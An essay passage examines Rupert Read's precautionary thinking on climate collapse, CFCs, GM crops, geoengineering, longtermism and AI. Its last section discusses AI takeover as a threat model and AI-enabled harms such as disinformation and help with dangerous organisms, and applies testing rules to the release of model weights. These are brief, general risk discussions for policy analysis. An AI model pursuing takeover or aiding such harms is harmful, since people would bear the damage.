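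The two claims are compatible because scientists can foresee that continued emissions will do severe damage but cannot say how bad it will get. They do not know, for example, how much methane stored near the poles will be released by warming and cause further warming. In *Parents for a Future*, Read calls such unknowns "grey feathers" on the white swan. The evidence is enough to justify cutting emissions, and the unknowns strengthen the case, as they do in his 2017 chapter.

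Read's claim that society will likely collapse within a few decades is less secure than his claim about severe damage. Part of his evidence is that climate scientists have told him in the pub that their published work is too conservative. They may be right, but a few private conversations cannot show what most climate scientists believe. Read does not treat collapse as certain, and he disagrees with Jem Bendell, his co-editor on the book *Deep Adaptation*, about whether it is inevitable.

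### What this asks of policy

Read supports a deadline for ending carbon emissions close to Extinction Rebellion's, which was 2025 in rich countries and 2030 everywhere. He admitted that this was impossible within ordinary politics, and rich countries missed the 2025 deadline. He wants citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen by lot, to make the decisions that elected politicians avoid. A French assembly made 149 climate recommendations, and Read says President Emmanuel Macron pledged to enact 146 of them.

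Read wants governments to act without waiting for scientists to link each disaster to human activity. He gives only limited support to research that makes these links, because it always examines harm already done. He draws a comparison with doping in sport, where officials ban a drug without proving that it caused each of the cyclist Lance Armstrong's victories.

Because emissions cuts may come too late, Read also wants two kinds of adaptation. Deep adaptation means preparing for a possible collapse, as insurance. Transformative adaptation means responding to damage in ways that also cut emissions and change how society works. For example, a government could restore wetlands, which absorb floods and store carbon, instead of relying on ever higher sea walls. Read also wants countries to grow more of their own food, and complains that Britain grows only half of what it eats. Growing more would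 help if trade broke down, but imports are insurance too, since a country that relied on its own fields could go hungry after one bad harvest.

Read's most troubling proposal is that a society living within ecological limits may one day have to tell some ill people that it "cannot justify treating you as much as you may wish". He mainly means costly treatment at the end of life, but he also mentions the endless search for cures, including cures for cancer. This fits badly with an argument that begins with love for one's own children, because a parent whose child had cancer would want the search to go on. Read admits that people would find such limits harder to accept than an end to consumerism.

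### What a sympathetic critic disputes

In an endorsement printed in *Parents for a Future*, the philosopher John Foster said that ordinary love for children "can motivate the radical changes" that might avert catastrophe. He was more doubtful about a later book by Read, *Do You Want to Know the Truth?* (2022), a call to action for people who already accept how serious the crisis is. In a review with the same title, Foster accepts Read's account of the danger and of the failure of international climate talks. He also welcomes Read's plan for a "moderate flank", a broad movement for people who would never join Extinction Rebellion's protests.

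Foster disagrees with Read about how change will happen. Read dismisses hopes of a worldwide revolution, but Foster thinks transformative adaptation amounts to a revolution, since it would change how people work, travel and are governed. Foster also doubts that telling the truth and protesting peacefully will be enough. Governments can use the law and the police against protesters, and Foster argues that many people are literally addicted to consumption, so they may be unable to stop even if they know they are harming themselves.

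If Foster is right about addiction, parents could accept every step of the argument from love and still not change how they live. Read partly concedes this in *Why Climate Breakdown Matters*, where he says the argument does not seem to be enough by itself. He hopes that grief, and the solidarity people often show after disasters, will move them to change.

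## What does Read's precaution imply for technology, including AI?

Societies usually allow a new technology until someone shows it does harm. In the 2017 chapter, Read calls this presumption "hubristic and dangerous" and blames scientism for it. He thinks people rightly trust well-tested science but then extend that trust to the products companies make with it. A product needs its own evidence, because chemists may fully understand a new pesticide's molecules while nobody knows what the pesticide will do to a river over thirty years.

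When the possible harm is ruinous, Read would reverse both the presumption and the burden of proof. He also wants fewer situations in which people have to argue about that burden.

### A principle that should make itself unnecessary

Read's second-order precautionary principle is that people should avoid creating situations in which they would need the ordinary principle. He gets it by rewording the Bergen Declaration, in which ministers wrote that policies must attack the causes of environmental degradation. In Read's version, policies must attack the causes of situations in which people have to consider precaution at all.

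People facing a ruinous threat of unknown size must either run the risk or take a precaution that may turn out to be unnecessary. They can avoid both by never creating the threat. Read mentions the fragile banking system as a similar case. When one bank's failure could wreck an economy, regulators must guess how likely the bank is to fail, but if every bank is small enough to fail safely, a wrong guess does little damage.

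Read argues that the more consistently a society follows the second-order principle, the less it will need the ordinary one, although the need will never quite reach zero. He is concerned only with uncertainties that could end in catastrophe, and doesn't object to others, such as the uncertainty of falling in love.

The precautionary principle works better for threats people create than for natural ones. Read says in an endnote that precaution would not apply to an asteroid storm too vast for anyone to resist. But what people can resist depends on their technology. In 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it, which nobody could have done a century earlier. A society that gives up powerful technology may avoid some dangers but lose its protection against others.

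### Testing, and the lesson of the refrigerator

Read accepts that the second-order principle would seriously slow technological progress. He wants long, rigorous testing in closed conditions for any potentially dangerous technology that can spread by itself, such as a genetically modified crop. If a technology cannot spread by itself but might do harm in large quantities, as a new refrigerant might, he wants companies to introduce it very slowly, starting on a small scale. In a note to their 2017 article, Read and O'Riordan add a stricter rule that people should not test a technology until somebody knows how to test it safely, because the test itself would be reckless.

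Refrigerants are Read's best example. From the 1930s manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which do not burn and are barely toxic. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorine from CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Joseph Farman and colleagues reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985. According to the press release for the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, the loss was at times far greater than scientists had calculated. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

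In *Why Climate Breakdown Matters*, Read writes that bromine-based refrigerants are "between ten and 110 times more effective" than CFCs at destroying ozone. He thinks that if manufacturers had chosen them instead, the damage would probably have become devastating before anybody understood it.

His range is roughly right, but it seems to mix two measures. Atom for atom, bromine destroys about 60 times as much ozone as chlorine, according to the World Meteorological Organization's assessments, and some older estimates were close to 100. Whole compounds differ less. The Montreal Protocol rates halon 1301, a very destructive bromine gas, at 10 and the main CFCs at 1.

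Even the lower figure would have left much less time to notice the damage. As an illustration, if emissions double every seven years and the damage depends on how much gas has built up, a gas ten times as destructive reaches any given level of damage about 23 years sooner, and one 60 times as destructive about 41 years sooner. A hole that opened around 1980 would then have opened in the late 1950s or around 1940, well before the warning of 1974. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 prize with Molina and Rowland, wrote in the abstract of a lecture, *Nobel Prize in Chemistry 1995*, that mankind had been "very lucky" and that things could have been far worse. Read's claim that bromine could have ended civilisation is less certain, though severe ozone loss everywhere would have harmed crops and sea life as well as people.

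The CFC example supports Read's sense of danger more than his testing rules. CFCs would have passed a small trial, because a few thousand refrigerators do no measurable damage to the ozone layer. Chemists found the danger by working out where the gas went. A slow introduction would have given them more time, if they had used it to investigate. It would also have kept older refrigerants in homes for longer, including methyl chloride, which had killed people when it leaked. Read's principle favours accepting that danger, since a leak harms one household and cannot ruin the planet, but the deaths would still have been a real harm.

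### Crops, chemicals and the climate

Farmers have grown genetically modified crops since the mid-1990s without a disaster. When that record was about twenty years long, Read and O'Riordan called it "no time at all" on an ecological time-scale. Statistics partly support them. If a disaster had a 9.5 per cent chance of happening each year, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of getting through thirty years without one, so the record alone rules out only large annual risks. But biologists also study what the inserted genes do and how often crop genes pass to wild plants, and most plant scientists put the danger much lower.

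Such a crop may be unable to satisfy Read's rules. *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty* argues that demonstrating safety would require studies outside the laboratory, but Read's chapter calls for closed testing and the note in the 2017 article rules out unsafe tests. If nobody may plant a crop outdoors until it has been shown to be safe there, the crop can never pass. In practice, this is a ban until someone invents a reliable way to contain the plants.

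In December 2015 the Philippine Supreme Court stopped field trials of an aubergine genetically modified to resist insects. *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty* welcomed this as the first ruling anywhere to make the precautionary principle decisive against genetically modified crops. The court reversed itself in July 2016 because the trials were already over, without finding that the aubergine was safe. In April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permits for growing the aubergine and Golden Rice, a rice modified to supply vitamin A, citing scientific uncertainty as the Supreme Court had in 2015.

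Read and O'Riordan would presume that no dose of a novel chemical is safe until there is good evidence that it is. American regulators often assume that a substance is harmless below some small concentration, such as one part in a million. Read and O'Riordan object that a low dose can do more harm than a high one. For example, a high dose of radiation may kill a cell, while a lower dose may turn it cancerous. This is true of a single cell, but a person has trillions of them, and radiation safety rules assume that a person's risk of cancer rises with the dose. Some chemicals that interfere with hormones are better evidence that a low dose can be more harmful.

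The presumption also makes evidence hard to get. Read and O'Riordan ask for "reliable epidemiological" grounds for thinking a low dose is safe, but epidemiologists study people already exposed to a substance. Read and O'Riordan admit leaving open how anyone could run such tests ethically. Animal tests and slow introduction could supply some of the evidence, if regulators accepted less than proof.

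Read's view of geoengineering, meaning deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate, follows more directly from the second-order principle. In the 2022 book he says people must at least discuss it, but he rejects most schemes because they endanger ecosystems to lower the temperature. Reflecting sunlight away from the Earth, for instance, would leave carbon dioxide in the air to acidify the oceans. It would also create a new threat, because much of the hidden warming would return within a few years if people suddenly stopped.

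Read's pessimism weakens this case. He thinks some level of social collapse is likely and that governments have failed to cut emissions. If so, leaving the climate alone may not avoid ruin either, and it is unclear how his principle applies when every option is ruinous. He could still oppose using such schemes, but he has less reason to oppose careful research into them.

### The cost of holding technology back

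Companies that find precaution too restrictive have promoted an "innovation principle". Read and O'Riordan describe it as weighing the benefits of innovation against known harm, which would leave out the unknown harms that precaution is meant to prevent. Its supporters in business usually make a more modest request, that lawmakers consider how any precautionary law would affect innovation. That version is compatible with precaution, except where the threat is ruin.

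The sociologist Steve Fuller is a more ambitious opponent. In *Precaution vs Promethean*, Read calls him an able representative of the "Promethean" side, named after the Titan who stole fire from the gods, and predicts that its struggle with precaution will define the century's politics. In *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014), Fuller and Veronika Lipińska defend risk-taking as central to being human. They want the state to encourage experimentation and compensate people who are harmed by it. This policy is attractive for medical trials with willing volunteers, but it fails when the risk is ruin, because nobody would be left to pay the compensation and most of the victims would never have volunteered.

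But delaying a technology can also cause deaths. The World Health Organization has estimated that lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and that about half of them die within a year. Golden Rice might have helped some of them. Covid-19 vaccines are a clearer case because billions of people received them within about a year of the first large trials. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that the vaccines prevented nearly 20 million deaths in their first year of use. Many of those people would have died if the introduction had been "very slow".

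In most cases of this kind, Read replies that safer alternatives exist. Children can get vitamin A from capsules and a varied diet, though many still do not. About the pandemic, he could say that waiting was dangerous, so his rule of slow introduction did not apply. That is reasonable, but a regulator must then compare the danger of the technology with the danger of doing without it, rather than just ask whether the technology is new.

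He also denies that precaution stifles invention. Read and O'Riordan cite the removal of lead from petrol as an innovation that precaution encouraged. The replacement of CFCs is another example. Manufacturers turned to hydrofluorocarbons, which do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase those down too. Hydrofluorocarbons were better than CFCs, but an alternative is not necessarily safe just because it avoids the previous danger.

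### Why Read opposes longtermism

Read wants politicians to plan for the seventh generation and even the "seven-hundred-and-seventy-seventh". Yet he fiercely criticises longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. The view is linked with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In *Is "longtermism" the cure or the sickness?*, Read draws on the philosopher Émile Torres, who calls longtermism a "dangerous secular credo". Torres objects to the idea that what matters most is a future in which humanity's successors colonise the galaxy. Read argues that if this future is so valuable, people can justify almost any sacrifice today to bring it about.

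His evidence includes a passage from Nick Beckstead's doctoral thesis suggesting that saving a life in a rich country may be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, because richer countries innovate more. Read takes this to mean that starvation in poor countries "doesn't matter so much". Beckstead compared the long-run effects of saving different lives, and did not say that it is acceptable to let the poor starve. But anyone who compares lives only by those effects will struggle to avoid the conclusion Read finds repugnant.

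In an article for The Conversation, Read also attacks Nick Bostrom's "freedom tag", a device that everyone would wear so that the authorities could watch for plots to destroy humanity. As Read says, Bostrom was serious about the idea, but he described it as a possible response to a world in which almost anyone could cause mass destruction, and he discussed the risk of tyranny. Both philosophers fear that an invention could destroy civilisation, but Bostrom considers watching the people who might misuse it, while Read would rather not have the invention.

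Read therefore proposes "the deliberate reduction of our techno-power". He imagines local economies of small farms, in which citizens decide democratically which technologies to develop. He complains that longtermists hardly consider this option, and suggests that their wealth and their funders may explain why. Even if he is right about their motives, the proposal has problems. If voters chose more technology, Read would have to give up either the reduction or the democracy. If only one country reduced its technological power, it might also become vulnerable to the others.

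### Read on AI

In the 2017 chapter, Read was "less bothered" than Bostrom by AI takeover, one of the dangers that longtermists discuss most. He thought that AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would need a high-energy industrial society, and that such a society would soon wreck its climate. Either people would cut back and such AI would never arrive, or they would carry on until civilisation collapsed and the machines stopped working. In both cases the world would reach "Peak Robot" before a takeover became plausible, so he saw no need to guard against one separately.

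In an endnote, Read also doubted that a machine could be intelligent without a body and a social life. Drawing on Wittgenstein and the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, he suspected that strong AI, by which he meant actual intelligence rather than a powerful imitation, would require robots that learn over long periods, roughly as infants do. He concluded that strong AI was "probably still a very long way off".

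This reasoning fails by Read's own standard. He relied on a forecast about invention when he left out the possibility that AI becomes dangerous before society reaches its ecological limits, yet he argues in the same chapter that nobody can predict inventions. Uncertainty about when strong AI will arrive means that it may come sooner as well as later, just as unreliable climate models mean that warming may be worse as well as milder. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) applies a similar rule to AI: the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

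Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure that ecological limits will come first and, if they do not, 90 per cent sure that strong AI will stay out of reach. That leaves a 1 per cent chance of strong AI. If strong AI had a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall risk would be one in a thousand, ten times the failure rate implied by the aircraft standard that Read and O'Riordan cite. Read partly recognised the problem, adding that he believed too strongly in precaution to gamble heavily on climate being the gravest threat.

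By September 2024, when he gave a keynote lecture in Vienna, Read was much more worried about AI. In the abstract, *What is to be done?*, he still finds it "very doubtful" that anyone will create a superintelligence, and says existing systems have less purpose of their own than an amoeba. But he thinks this "Stupid AI" could destroy humanity or greatly diminish it. It could spread disinformation, make accidental nuclear war or a financial meltdown more likely, and help people make dangerous organisms. It might also slowly spoil human relationships. He thinks critics exaggerate the danger of AI acting on its own and probably underrate the danger from people who profit from it. He calls it insane to leave the technology largely unregulated.

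In 2025, AI models without bodies or anything like an infancy reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students. Language models trained on protein sequences had already designed enzymes that worked in laboratory tests. This progress makes outdated Read's premises that powerful machine intelligence was a very long way off and that language models have no grasp of physical reality, but not his claim that they lack purposes of their own. His case for restraint doesn't depend on those premises, because the harms he listed in 2024 require only powerful tools and careless or greedy owners. More capable AI strengthens that case.

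AI has also advanced before ecological limits could restrain it. Read still expects hard times, and in *A Climate Majority Scenario* (2026) he outlines what he considers a reasonable best case for a world in crisis. But a future crisis cannot protect anyone from AI that is already dangerous.

The Vienna abstract calls for policy and political action without naming particular rules, but the 2017 rules suggest some. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them and the company cannot recall them. Such a model is like a crop that spreads, so Read's rule would require long closed testing before release. A model that stays on the company's own computers is more like a refrigerant, since the company can withdraw it and could start with a small number of users. Closed tests can show whether a model will help someone design a virus, but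 they reveal much less about how it will affect friendships or elections, because those harms, like damage to the ozone layer, may appear only after millions of people have used it.
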